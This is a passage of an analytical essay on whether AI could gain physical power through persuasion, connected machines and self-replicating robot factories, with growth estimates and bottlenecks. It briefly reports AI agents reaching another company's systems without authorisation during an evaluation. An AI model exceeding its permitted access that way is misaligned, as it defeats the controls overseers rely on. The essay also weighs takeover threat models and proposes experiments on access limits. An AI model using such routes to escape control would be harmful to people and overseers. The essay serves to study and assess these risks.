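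The study is good evidence that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in text. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a charity part of a £1 bonus hardly goes against one's own interests. How much it matters that the effect fades depends on the request. Someone who agrees to post a parcel tonight will have done it before the effect wears off, but a construction crew has to turn up for months, so wages would work much better than persuasion that fades.

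### Connected machines

Software already opens valves, switches power lines and drives forklifts, so an AI could also act through equipment that people have built. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents reached the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without authorisation during a security evaluation in July 2026.

Access to a computer gives an AI only as much physical power as the connected equipment has. A program that controls a building's heating can make the rooms too hot, but it can't lay a brick. Engineers also build in limits that no command can override, such as a boiler's relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high.

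An AI can more easily use connected machines to disrupt things than to build them. An AI that used these machines against people would still need someone to repair its power station and replace its chips. To do without people, it would need machines that can build and maintain other machines.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how such machines might multiply. Their research note, which they call rough, divides the process into three stages:

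1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI watches people work through cameras and microphones, advises them and plans whole factories better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this makes workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while former office staff double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because the factories together can reproduce everything they contain.
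3. **Nanotechnology.** Machines on an atomic scale build larger things. Small machines could multiply faster, as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

An online version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the tenfold rise could happen within a few years. That seems optimistic. The most productive firms may do well partly because they employ the most productive workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the same improvement twice.

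For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the stock of robots could double, using two methods. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (written as "bn" in the note, evidently a slip). If all that output had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut the doubling time to a year or less.

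The second method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the rate of a highly productive person might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, but cheap AI thinking lowers it to about one year.

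The main text therefore gives a doubling time of about a year, though the appendix ends with "a few years". Both methods leave out shortages of materials and assume that thinking is cheap, that robots can do all physical work as well as people, and that owners use the output to build more machines. The assumption about robots is a large one, since today's robots still struggle with long household tasks.

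The first method also treats all manufactured goods as interchangeable, but a cheese factory can't make machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accounts for these differences with government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Binder calculates that if machines did the work and most output went into expanding all the industries together, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

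Binder's method is better, but he also assumes that robots can do the work. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run machinery. Even if he is right, the AI would have to be much more capable than one that can only write and plan.

### From thousands of robots to billions

If a stock of robots doubles every D years, the time it takes to grow from N₀ to N is

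$$t = D \log_2 \frac{N}{N_0}$$

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. If the world has 3.6 billion workers and one robot replaces one worker, a stock of 100,000 robots would have to double about 15 times to replace them all.

| Starting stock | Doubling every year | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 robots | 15 years | 45 years |
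| 10 million robots | 8.5 years | 25 years |

The difference between "about a year" and "a few years" therefore amounts to several decades. These times would shrink if robots became cheaper to make as production grew. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. The total time would never exceed 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or six years, however many robots were built.

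This growth would hit a limit, which Davidson and Hadshar suggest would be energy. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a person. To supply that energy, solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to catch a quarter of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and land covers only 29% of the planet. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for physical output eventually doubling every week. Such speeds are better understood as estimates of what physics might allow than as forecasts.

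### Today's robots, and what would limit more

Actual production is much smaller. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind companies made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
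| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The trend for humanoid robots is a poor guide because it starts from a very small number, and most buyers want them for research or marketing rather than useful work.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think that three years later the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went into humanoids.

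Raw materials look less restrictive. If the number of robots doubled every year, companies would make half of the 3.6 billion robots in the final year. At 60 kilograms each, those 1.8 billion robots would weigh about 110 million tonnes, less than the cars the world makes in a year. But building them with present designs would take 3,600 times today's output of the scarcest reducers. Binder expects minerals to slow growth only a little, because mining is about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run short, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

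Energy would matter sooner, because 3.6 billion robots each drawing 500 watts around the clock would use about half as much electricity as the world now generates. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, so the electricity supply might slow the growth of robots without stopping it.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, 40,000 construction workers and at least as many people to run the plants. AI might do better than these estimates, which leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary people manage the expansion. Still, nobody could build factories on that scale in secret. In its early years, an industrial explosion would depend on workers, investors and officials who issue permits, any of whom could stop it.

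Binder argues that if one country banned automated factories, another would allow them and become much richer and better armed. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* summarises an interview in which he says that holding growth down would be unstable and defends the claim that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

But a country's own permission isn't enough. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the governments that control exports of key equipment could hold back many other countries if they agreed to. Competition is still a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because people may be able to limit AI's power but choose not to. The factories' owners would gain physical power first, and an AI would gain it only if they handed over or lost control of the machines.

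### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could test the effects of intelligence and access separately. They could put a weaker and a stronger model in a simulated company, give each either narrow or wide access, and have defenders try to stop it from taking over the company's machines. Suppose that with wide access the weaker model succeeds in 20% of runs and the stronger one in 60%. If narrow access cuts those figures to 1% and 2%, limiting access works well against both models. If it cuts them to 1% and 40%, the stronger model's intelligence has largely made up for its lack of access, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

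The case that an AI without a body can gain physical power would be stronger if AI persuaded people outside the laboratory to make large sacrifices against their own interests, especially if those people knew they were talking to a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor's opposing case would be stronger if unauthorised access became rarer as models improved, and if companies kept restrictions that lost them business.

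The hours of human work that go into each robot are a better indicator of the industrial explosion than the number of robots made each year, because output can grow while each robot still takes as much human work as before. Davidson and Hadshar's second stage will have begun if those hours fall towards zero across the whole supply chain, including mines and power stations, and a factory can produce equipment worth as much as itself within a year.
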